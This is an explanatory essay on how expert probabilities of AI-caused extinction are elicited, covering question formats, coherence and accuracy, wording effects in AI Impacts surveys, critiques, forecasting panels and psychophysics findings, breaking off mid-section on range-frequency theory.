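# Relative and absolute ways of eliciting expert probabilities of AI catastrophe

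## The question and the formats in which it can be asked

Expert elicitation is the practice of asking people with relevant knowledge to state their uncertainty in a form that others can use, most often as a probability. Analysts use it when records of past cases are thin or missing, as they are for AI catastrophe. Since 2016, a series of surveys has collected AI researchers' opinions on where the technology is heading. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, to which 2,778 researchers replied. Answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. One suggested remedy is to ask for comparisons instead of bare percentages, such as whether AI is more likely than nuclear war to end humanity, and how many times more likely. Whether comparisons give better answers depends on what "better" means and how the answers will be used.

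### One belief in five formats

Suppose an AI researcher thinks there is a 0.5% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and a 0.1% chance that nuclear war does. An interviewer could ask about the first belief in five ways.

| Request | Answer | How to get a probability from it |
|---|---|---|
| A percentage | 0.5% | Divide by 100 |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 200 | Divide 1 by X |
| A ratio to nuclear war | 5 times as likely | Multiply by the probability for nuclear war (0.1%) |
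| The likelier of the two | AI | Impossible; the probability for nuclear war gives only a lower bound |
| A lottery with the same chance | 5 winning tickets in 1,000 | Divide winning tickets by all tickets |

The probability in the last column is a degree of belief. In *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, a handbook for interviewers prepared for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, Stael von Holstein and Matheson (1978) define it as a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly a person believes an event will occur. Two people with different information can give different numbers without either making a mistake. Probability can also mean a frequency, but that meaning is of little use here. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put the yearly risk of dying in a flood in the United States at 1 in 8 million, a figure that comes from counting, but they point out that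 many important risks are unique and have no reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases to count.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti made the notion more concrete by tying it to bets. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* presents it, your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The researcher above would buy or sell a bet that pays one dollar on extinction for half a cent.

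Percentages, "1 in X" and odds all carry the same information. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.5% is odds of 0.005/0.995, or 1 to 199. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again. Odds and probability are almost equal for rare events but differ more as the probability rises. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 80% is odds of 4. People often use the two terms interchangeably. For example, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which proposes a scale of likelihood levels for AI hazards, labels its columns "odds range" but uses "1 in 10" to mean a probability of 10%.

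Percentages can be too coarse for small probabilities, since someone who writes only whole numbers cannot express 0.5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with bets. If the prize divides into only 100 parts, the measurement cannot distinguish a logical contradiction from eight heads in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 256.

A ratio between the probabilities of two events gives the probability of one only if the other's is known. In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, Elliott separates approaches that measure belief through relations between beliefs from those that measure it through choices. Ratios belong to the first group. In another work, Elliott uses the example of a person who has half as much confidence in one result of a coin toss as in the coin landing either heads or tails. This ratio gives a probability of 50%, because heads-or-tails is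 certain. Extinction by nuclear war is far from certain, so saying that an AI catastrophe is "five times as likely" could mean 0.5% against 0.1% or 5% against 1%.

Asking only which of two events is more likely yields the least information, but there is a case for asking no more than that. In *Comparative Probabilities*, Konek says he has no opinion on how the chance of copper passing one price threshold in 2025 compares with the chance of nickel passing another. He is neither more confident in one than the other nor equally confident in both. Anyone who gives a percentage for each event ranks them, even without an opinion on which is more likely. A comparative format can allow the answer "no view", which may be the honest one on a subject as murky as extinction.

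The lottery format uses comparisons to produce a numerical probability. *Building Decision Models*, a set of teaching slides, shows the usual arrangement. The expert chooses between two gambles with the same prizes, a trip to Hawaii or a can of coke. The first pays the trip if event A happens and the coke if it does not. The second pays the trip with probability p and the coke otherwise. The interviewer changes p, often with a coloured wheel so that the expert sees no figures, until the expert has no preference. That value of p is the expert's probability for A. At each step, the expert only has to judge whether A is more or less likely than the known chance of winning the trip in the second gamble.

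This procedure fails for extinction if taken literally. A trip to Hawaii is worthless once humanity is gone, so an expert who thinks A is exactly as likely as winning on the wheel should still choose the wheel, and the interviewer will keep lowering p far below the expert's actual probability for A. The interviewer has to leave out the prizes and ask only which event is more likely.

Everyday events such as dice rolls, coin tosses and deaths by flood can replace the wheel as a reference, but the conversion is then only as accurate as the probability assigned to the reference event. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* illustrates the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 with rolling a double six on two dice three times in a row, which has a probability of (1/36)³, or 1 in 46,656. An expert who chose that band because an AI hazard seemed about as likely as those three rolls would have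 overstated their belief by a factor of at least 46.

### The same event or a different one

Two answers are comparable only if they concern the same event, and in this literature they often do not. The survey by Grace and colleagues had three versions of its extinction question, and each respondent saw at most one. All three asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first named future AI advances as the cause and set no time limit. The second narrowed the cause to humans' inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third kept the broad cause but set a limit of 100 years. Disempowerment, on a natural reading, includes futures in which everybody lives but people have permanently lost their say over what happens. Forecasting tournaments often define catastrophe differently, as the death of more than 10% of humans within five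 years. That threshold is some 800 million deaths, which most of humanity would survive. This definition includes sudden extinction but excludes disempowerment without deaths.

Stael von Holstein and Matheson's clairvoyance test is a useful check for such definitions. A definition passes if a clairvoyant could give the answer without first asking for clarification. "More than 10% of people dead in five years" passes easily, but "severe disempowerment" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask how severe. Two experts who give it probabilities of 3% and 15% may simply have pictured different futures.

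The event an estimate refers to can also change when one author cites another. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, about 1 in 30 for an engineered pandemic and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, as chances of human extinction. Ord was estimating the chances of existential catastrophe, which also includes an unrecoverable collapse that some people survive.

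A person can consistently give 0.5% for extinction by 2100 and 8% for extinction or disempowerment at any time, because these are different events. A framing effect is a change in the answer when only the wording or response format changes and the event stays the same. To find one, a researcher must hold everything else fixed, either by asking the same people twice or by assigning formats at random. Comparisons across surveys rarely do this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll at Harvard University with a question adapted from a survey of AI researchers. The audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% band, while the researchers' median was 5%. The audience ticked bands instead of writing numbers, but the comparison can't show how much of the gap this caused, because the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, the question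 had an added parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", and more than two years had passed since the survey.

### Coherence and accuracy

Degrees of belief are coherent when they obey the rules of probability. The classic argument for coherence is the Dutch book, in which a person whose betting prices break these rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey, quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought it absurd that such a person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered", a point that bears directly on response formats.

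The simplest way an expert's answers about AI can break the rules of probability is by giving part of an outcome a higher probability than the whole. *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* (Renooij, 2001) describes the best-known demonstration, in which people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and most judge it likelier that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. In the AI surveys, the median probability was 10% for extinction through loss of control but 5% for extinction through AI advances, which includes loss of control. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no single person contradicted themselves. A subtler error is to give a set of outcomes a lower probability than the sum of its separate parts, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warns forecasters against.

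An expert's answers must also agree across equivalent formats. A probability of 0.5% is the same as 1 in 200, odds of 1 to 199, or a 99.5% chance that the event does not happen. Ratios must multiply consistently. If an expert says AI is 5 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and nuclear war is 10 times as likely as an asteroid, then AI must be 50 times as likely as an asteroid. An expert who instead says 20 times must change at least one of the three ratios. When experts only rank events, the corresponding rule is transitivity, which Konek includes among de Finetti's axioms: if X is at least as likely as Y, and Y is at least as likely as Z, then X is at least as likely as Z.

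Forecasts can be coherent and still not reflect what the forecaster believes. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, an online discussion of the problem, suggests telling forecasters what their numbers imply. For example, someone who gives 1% to all biological risks and 0.8% to natural pandemics has implied that 80% of the biological risk is natural, which they may well not believe.

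Accuracy is how closely forecasts match what happens. Suppose a city has rain on 30 days in 100. One forecaster says every morning that the chance of rain is 80% and the chance of a dry day is 20%. These forecasts are coherent because they add to 100%, but they are far off. A second forecaster says 31% for rain and 66% for dry. These add to 97%, so they are incoherent, but they are much more accurate.

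Real frequencies obey the rules of probability, so a set of answers that breaks those rules must contain an error, and the size of the violation sets a minimum for the size of the error. If a person gives 0.5% in one format and 1 in 2 million in another, the answers differ by a factor of 10,000, so at least one is wrong by a factor of 100 or more (the square root of 10,000), whatever the right number is. Coherence does not show that answers are accurate or limit how wrong they can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a view demanding only coherence lacks "an analogue of truth".

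Renooij says an interviewer should check at the end of a session whether the probabilities match observed frequencies, whether they are coherent, and whether the expert would give them again on another day. Renooij adds that the first check is often impossible because nobody can observe the events. Human extinction is such a case. Karger and colleagues conclude that coherence checks are most valuable where accuracy is hard to test and judged probabilities are close to zero. The argument is reasonable, but coherence is easy to achieve. An expert who settles on 5% and converts it to "1 in 20" will give perfectly consistent answers in both formats, but this shows only that the expert did the arithmetic correctly.

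### Level and relative structure

If the researcher at the start had said 0.005% for AI and 0.001% for nuclear war, the level of both probabilities would be a hundred times lower, but their relative structure would be the same because AI would still be five times as likely. A format can elicit one of these well and the other poorly, so it matters which one a decision requires.

Deciding where to spend the next dollar mostly requires knowing how probabilities compare with each other. Karger and colleagues propose to judge a policy by its absolute risk mitigation, which is the probability of the catastrophe without the policy minus the probability with it, and to prefer the policy with the most mitigation per dollar. They emphasize absolute reductions because halving a threat of 1 in 1,000 is worth more than halving one of 1 in 100,000. It is worth a hundred times as much, and that ratio would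 be the same if both threats were ten times smaller.

In symbols, let a dollar spent on AI remove a share *a* of the AI risk, and a dollar spent on nuclear war a share *n* of the nuclear risk. The AI dollar does more good when

a × p(AI) > n × p(nuclear), which is the same as p(AI)/p(nuclear) > n/a.

The calculation uses only the ratio of the two probabilities. If an AI catastrophe is five times as likely as nuclear war, the dollar should go to AI when nuclear programmes are three times as effective per dollar at cutting their own risk, and to nuclear war when they are eight times as effective. Knowing only that AI is the likelier danger would not settle either case. The calculation assumes that the two catastrophes are equally bad and that any error in the expert's estimates multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. An expert who overstates the probability for AI tenfold but gets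 nuclear war right will give a ratio that is ten times too high.

Other decisions turn on the level. A regulator who will license a system only if its chance of causing a catastrophe is below some tolerable limit, say 1 in 10,000, learns nothing from hearing that AI is five times as dangerous as nuclear war. The scheme in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* works by levels throughout. It crosses bands of likelihood, each a factor of 10 wide, with grades of harm to give a risk level from 0 to 9, and moving every estimate down by a factor of 100 would shift it two bands and could change what an assessor does about it. Karger and colleagues mention a cruder cut-off, a "noticeability threshold" of perhaps 1%, below which policymakers might ignore a danger altogether. (Their advice is to educate the policymakers and leave the forecasts alone.)

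The level also determines whether any spending is worthwhile. Karger and colleagues imagine three policies: one costs $1 million and cuts a risk by 1%, another costs $100 million and cuts it by 2%, and the last costs $1 billion and cuts it by 5%. The cheapest policy cuts the risk most per dollar, while a government with $100 million to spend would cut it most by choosing the middle one. If every reduction were really a thousand times smaller, both choices would stay the same, but the middle policy might no longer be worth $100 million.

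## How much wording changes the answers of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. Its surveys randomly assign researchers different versions of some questions, which makes them much better evidence of the effects of wording than a comparison between separate polls. Changes in wording shifted estimates of the probability of extinction by a few percentage points and estimates of dates by decades.

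### The surveys

The 2016 survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied (21%). In 2022, a random half of the authors at the same conferences received an almost identical questionnaire, and 738 replied (17%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2023 survey, for which the organisers added four more publication venues, wrote to about 20,000 people and offered each $50. Of those with working addresses, 2,778 replied (15%).

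AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and said in October 2025, in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, that the results would come "soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark.

Each respondent in 2023 saw only part of the questionnaire. For questions about dates, half of the respondents gave years for stated probabilities and the other half gave probabilities for stated years. For extinction, about half got the first version in the table below, and about a quarter got each of the next two. Nearly everyone also got the question in the last row.

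### Four questions about extinction

The figures come from the two published versions of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
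| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run outcome of advanced AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

Answers varied far more between researchers than between versions of the question. According to Kauk, the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%, and the standard deviation was 23 percentage points. The highest and lowest means in the first three rows are only 5 points apart. Kauk also put the first question to 241 language models, whose answers were much closer together, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is little evidence of accuracy, because the models had probably been trained on the published polls.

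If the answers are coherent, adding a limit of 100 years should lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. It lowered the mean by 1.8 points and left the median at 5%, as one would expect if the researchers think that any AI catastrophe would come within that time.

The answers to the fourth question are harder to reconcile with those to the first. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which should make an AI catastrophe more likely. The question also covered any "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as an example. Its mean answer should therefore have been at least as high as the first question's, but it was little more than half as high. The response format may be part of the reason. Respondents gave the probability of a single event in the first question, but had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad,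 in the fourth. Giving the worst outcome a higher probability therefore left less for the other four.

That explanation is less convincing because the gap isn't stable. In 2022 the same two questions had means of 14% and 15.7%. Answers to the fourth question have also varied, even with its wording unchanged. When another team put it to NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019, the median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

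### When a part seems likelier than the whole

In both 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median probability of extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction through AI in general, although the general case includes loss of control.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, offers a psychological explanation. In ordinary probability theory, an event has the same probability however people describe it. In support theory, people judge descriptions. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

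P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If "AI causes extinction" has a support of 1 and the opposite has a support of 18, the judged probability is 1/19, or about 5%. Support theory's main claim is that listing the possibilities that a broad description covers tends to increase its support, because people overlook possibilities until reminded of them. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students gave death from "natural causes" a lower probability than the sum of their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes.

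"Future AI advances" is vague and may bring few concrete scenarios to mind, while "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" describes one. If that scenario doubles the support from 1 to 2, the judged probability becomes 2/20, or 10%.

This fits the medians. Under support theory, people give a broad description no more support than the total they give its parts when judging each part separately. The theory therefore allows a single part to get more support than the whole, as happened in the survey, but doesn't predict it. The Linda problem is a closer parallel, because many people judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

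Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, suggested a more mundane explanation when the 2022 results came out. Different people had answered the two questions, and the median happened to lie near the divide between 5% and 10%. Few people answer 7% or 8% because they prefer round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of the respondents give 10% or more. In 2023, 47% did so for AI in general and 51% for loss of control, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median.

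Means do not jump in this way, so they give a fairer test. In 2022 the mean was 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI in general. With about 150 answers to each question, the standard error of this 4.8-point gap is roughly 2.7 points, so it could easily be chance. In 2023 the gap shrank to 3.2 points, but the samples were at least four times as large and the standard error fell to 1.2 points. Chance would produce a gap of that size less than once in a hundred surveys. The gap between 47% and 51% is less clear, at a little under two standard errors. Grace's explanation accounts for the doubled median, but wording probably still has a small effect.

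### Dates

Wording had much larger effects on forecasts of when AI will overtake people. The surveys asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

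| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 75 | 104 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what causes it. They point out that the two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people of particular obstacles. Some may also have pictured employers replacing their workers, although the question asked only whether machines could do the work. If so, they were answering about a different event,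 and the gap would not strictly be a framing effect.

A cleaner test varied only whether respondents supplied years or probabilities. One group saw probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take for machines to have each chance of outperforming humans at every task. The other group saw dates 10, 20 and 40 years ahead and gave a probability for each. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% after 17 years in the group that supplied years and after 34 years in the group that supplied probabilities.

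Both groups were describing the same curve, so the form of the question should not affect their answers. But the first group gave human-level AI a better than even chance of arriving within twenty years, while the second gave it a less than even chance. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022, and each time the answers of people who supplied probabilities implied later dates. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, and they reach 2047 by giving the two equal weight.

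They also tried an indirect method based on a relative question. Respondents estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If someone has worked in an area for 5 years and thinks it has covered a fifth of the distance in that time, the rest would take another 20 years at constant speed. The median from this calculation was 19 years, close to the 24 years in the combined forecast for tasks and far from the 93 years for occupations. The agreement gives mild support to the shorter forecast, but each answer concerns only one area of AI, and the calculation assumes constant speed, whereas 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

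Asking the same question each time makes surveys from different years comparable, but a different question can still show a different trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected wait fell by nearly a fifth for tasks but rose by nearly a fifth for occupations. Between 2022 and 2023, it fell from 37 years to 24 for tasks and from 142 years to 93 for occupations. The drop was much larger for occupations in years, but about 35% in both cases.

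### Answer lists

AI Impacts had respondents enter their probability of extinction in a blank box. Another survey on existential catastrophe from AI offered a list of 33 probabilities from 0.0001% to 100%. A researcher who had run a similar survey with a blank box objected that fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two were above 90%, and argued that respondents would infer from this that low answers are normal. The low options also came first, though the researcher doubted that this mattered much.

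The complaint is plausible. The middle option on the list was 20%, whereas it would have been 50% on a list with even steps from 0% to 100%, and unsure respondents may drift towards the middle. But even steps can also bias answers. If the options go up by fives, someone who believes the probability is 0.1% must choose between 0%, which means catastrophe is impossible, and 5%, which is fifty times too high. Settling the dispute would take an experiment that randomly assigns respondents to one list or the other. Different results from two surveys do not settle it, and neither do the bands in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, for the reasons given earlier.

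Some surveys have not asked for probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a 2022 poll of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36% of whom agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The comparison makes the size of the harm easier to picture. But the answers don't show how likely the researchers thought such a catastrophe was, because one may call a 1% chance plausible while another reserves the word for chances of at least 20%.

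### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), he objects that many of them are written from the viewpoint of people who already believe in the danger. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argues that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion, and would prefer a careful analysis of each risk.

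The objection about assumptions applies only to the fourth question in the extinction table. The other three do not require respondents to assume that such machines will exist, so a sceptic could answer 0%, as some did. Those three questions also had higher means, so the assumption does not seem to have inflated the results. A subtler objection is that merely asking about extinction brings it to mind, which support theory suggests could by itself raise the estimate. Every version mentioned extinction, so comparing them cannot show how large that effect is.

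Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without saying how extinction would happen. Specifying a mechanism would make the question clearer but might also raise the answers. The one version that narrowed the cause, to loss of control, got the highest estimates.

Grace replied in the same article that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. This is a fair defence of asking the question, but it does not show how much to trust the resulting percentages.

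### Who replied

The survey's response rate was 15%, and worried researchers may have been more willing to take part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was among those who ignored the invitation. She suggested that people keen to have their voices heard were more likely to reply. She added that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, a gap that a higher response rate would not fix.

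AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction. The organisers also compared public information on samples of people who had and had not replied, and found that women, researchers in industry and highly cited authors were underrepresented. Most of these traits had little connection with the forecasts.

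The best evidence that activists did not produce the headline number comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of very advanced AI. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey to spread alarm. Other kinds of bias remain possible, since about 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering any questions, and their views are unknown.

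In one of its arguments, AI Impacts supposes that the least worried 5% of respondents all quit early and that the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then lie at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the median barely moves when so many people wrote exactly 5%. The same clustering on round numbers let a few people double the median in the loss-of-control version. The mean, or the share of answers above some threshold, would be a more sensitive test for small biases.

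### What the numbers can be used for

A more basic worry is that researchers who write "5%" mean something far smaller. A survey of the public strengthened this worry when examples of rare events and a "1 in X" format lowered estimates almost a millionfold. AI Impacts replies that someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%. If 5% meant less than 1%, it would also be unclear what the many researchers who wrote 10% or 50% meant. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably seen other examples of rare events, gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

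The first reply deals with rounding, but a respondent may also have no number in mind and use 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about". Others could still mean 50% literally. Such answers would rank the researchers correctly from least to most worried but give the wrong level of worry for many of them. The third reply is stronger, though people who spend years thinking about AI risk may do so because they were already worried.

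Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They distinguish three sources of probabilities: past records, tested theory and personal judgment. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from known physics and observed sizes. There is no record of AI catastrophe and no tested theory of it, so estimates rest on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not restrict what people do based on probabilities that others cannot check.

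A good record on other questions would not solve the problem, because a forecaster can greatly overstate every tiny risk and still do well under ordinary scoring. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster says 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. When the event fails to happen, the squared error is 0.01², or 0.0001, while a perfect forecaster's error would be almost exactly zero. By comparison, a single 30% forecast for something that does not happen has an error of 0.09, which is 900 times that of the 1% forecast.

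This argument also applies to ratios. If nothing in the record shows how likely an AI catastrophe is, the record also doesn't show that it is five times as likely as nuclear war. A ratio can still be useful if the expert exaggerates both dangers by the same factor, but that assumption would also need evidence.

AI Impacts accepts much of the criticism. Its list of the survey's limitations begins with inconsistent and unreliable predictions, and it recommends treating the answers as rough estimates that need more analysis instead of acting on the exact figures. It gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. The survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which people used to deny. Governments must also act on some guess about the future, even if they never state it, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

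The first reason holds despite all of the wording effects in the surveys. Depending on the wording, 38% or 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, so concern is common in the field either way. Whether the second reason holds depends on the decision. A choice between funding a little safety research and none would hardly change if the true median were 2% instead of 5%, but a rule that weighs a specific cost against a specific probability requires more precision than these answers have.

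### Newer panels

The largest recent project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. According to *Introducing LEAP*, it sends monthly questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people who forecast accurately in past tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each description best fitted the world. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected.

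The two quantities can be very different. A forecaster might think there is a 60% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will vote for that description, and a 40% chance of stagnation, in which nobody will. The most likely vote is then 100% and the average expected vote is 60%, and the question does not make clear which to report. Another forecaster might be certain that the world will be a borderline case and that exactly 23% of the panel will call it rapid, so an answer of 23% would express no uncertainty. Critics also complained, in a similar objection to the one about the list of 33 probabilities, that even the "slow" description included a good deal of progress, which could pull answers upwards.

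LEAP has also used comparisons, but to measure the expected size of AI's effects rather than their probability. It asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past inventions, and the median expert chose a "technology of the century", on a par with electricity or the car. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that when the panel returned to the subject of AI's impact in spring 2026, expectations had risen over nine months.

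A Forecasting Research Institute staff member wrote in an online discussion of the first report from the institute's LEAP panel that LEAP includes tests of framing and that results would follow. The panel's survey of major AI harms in May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, varied the circumstances instead of the framing. Experts and superforecasters considered a major harmful event caused by AI more likely than not by 2050. For many questions, they also gave estimates under specific scenarios of AI progress, so that the institute could calculate how much risk rapid progress would add. For example, if a forecaster puts the risk at 4% under slow progress and 12% under rapid progress, rapid progress triples the risk and adds 8 percentage points. If both estimates are twice as high as they should be, rapid progress still triples the risk but adds only 4 points.

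## What psychophysics found about putting numbers on impressions

Experiments in psychophysics, the study of how physical magnitudes relate to judged ones, suggest that people are bad at attaching absolute numbers to single impressions and much better at putting impressions in order. Their judgments of ratios fall somewhere in between. Experimenters can measure the intensity of a light or count the white dots in a picture, and then compare the result with what people say. The AI surveys can't show which wording brings people closest to the truth, because nobody knows the true probability of catastrophe.

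### Three laws

In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference people can notice between two weights grows with the weights themselves. Weber's law is

ΔI / I = k,

where I is the intensity of the stimulus, ΔI is the smallest noticeable change and k is a constant for each sense. If k is 0.02, a person holding 100 grams notices 2 extra grams, while a person holding 1,000 grams needs 20.

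Gustav Fechner turned this into a scale of sensation in 1860. He assumed that every just noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation, so that counting the steps up from the faintest detectable stimulus, I₀, measures how strong a sensation is. The count gives a logarithm:

S = c × log(I / I₀).

If k is 0.02, each step multiplies the weight by 1.02. Going from 100 grams to 200 takes 35 steps, and going from 200 to 400 takes another 35, so doubling the weight always adds the same amount of sensation.

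The American psychologist S. S. Stevens thought that Fechner's assumption was wrong, and in the 1950s he asked people to put numbers on their sensations directly. The answers roughly followed a power law,

S = a × I^b,

with a different exponent b for each sense. For brightness b is about 1/3, so a light must be eight times as intense to look twice as bright. For the length of a line it is close to 1.

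Both laws predict that a stronger stimulus produces a stronger sensation, so how people rank stimuli can't show which law is right. But doubling a stimulus adds a fixed amount to the sensation under Fechner's law and multiplies it by a fixed factor under Stevens's. So someone who says "twice as bright" may not have judged a ratio at all.

### Scales from numbers and scales from choices

Stevens's method, magnitude estimation, comes in two versions. With a fixed standard, the experimenter shows people a light, calls its brightness 10 and asks them to rate other lights in proportion. Without one, people choose their own number for the first light. One person might then give three lights 10, 20 and 40, and another might give them 3, 6 and 12. Dividing each person's answers by their geometric mean (20 for the first person, 6 for the second) turns both sets into 0.5, 1 and 2. This removes the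 overall level, which each person chose freely, and keeps the ratios. A fixed standard serves the same purpose as a reference event of agreed probability in a question about AI risk.

Louis Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, from 1927, builds a scale without asking anybody for a number. Thurstone assumed that the impression a stimulus makes varies from moment to moment around an average, following a normal distribution, and that people choose whichever stimulus seems stronger at that moment. The distance between two averages is then

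μ(A) − μ(B) = z × √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)),

where the σs are the spreads of the two impressions, ρ is their correlation and z is the point on the standard normal curve that has the share of choices for A below it. In the simplest version the square root is the same for every pair and serves as the unit.

Suppose 84% of experts say that AI is likelier than nuclear war to cause extinction. That share corresponds to a z-score of 1, which places AI one unit above nuclear war on a scale of judged likelihood. If 84% also say that nuclear war is likelier than an asteroid to cause extinction, AI should be two units above the asteroid, and about 98% of experts should say that AI is likelier than the asteroid. If only 90% say so, the three dangers don't fit on one such scale. The scale has no zero, so it can't be used to calculate how many times as likely one danger is as another. The method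 also fails when all the experts agree on which of two dangers is likelier, because the z-score is then infinite.

People may give different answers when they state a number than when they make a choice, even if both come from the same impressions. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, had 28 people bid for lotteries and fitted a model in which people have only noisy impressions of the chance and the prize. The impressions of money are logarithmic, so how easily people can tell two sums apart depends on their ratio, as in Weber's law. The model fitted best when it included a third source of noise, from finding the right point on the scale of possible bids. An expert who writes down a percentage also has to find a point on a scale, while one who picks the likelier of two events needs only impressions of those events.

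### How few levels people can identify

In an absolute identification task, people learn a number for each of, say, ten tones, then hear the tones in random order and try to recall each one's number. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, report that people who almost never confuse two neighbouring tones when those are the only two will often confuse them in a larger set.

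Researchers measure performance in bits. Naming two equally common tones without error takes 1 bit, four tones 2 bits and eight tones 3. In an experiment by Stewart and colleagues, 19 students tried to name ten tones, each 25% higher in frequency than the one below. They averaged 1.41 bits, equivalent to naming between two and three tones without error. Guest, Adelman and Kent, in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, put the usual ceiling at just over two bits, or a little more than four levels. Spacing the tones further apart hardly helps, which suggests that hearing isn't the limit.

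The errors also follow patterns. In another experiment with 120 students, Stewart and colleagues found that the students overused the labels in the middle of the scale. The students' answers were also biased towards the previous tone and slightly away from the tones before that.

People spread their answers over whatever range they meet as well. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory treats a judgment as a compromise between an item's position in the range and its rank among the other items:

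J = w × R + (1 − w) × F.

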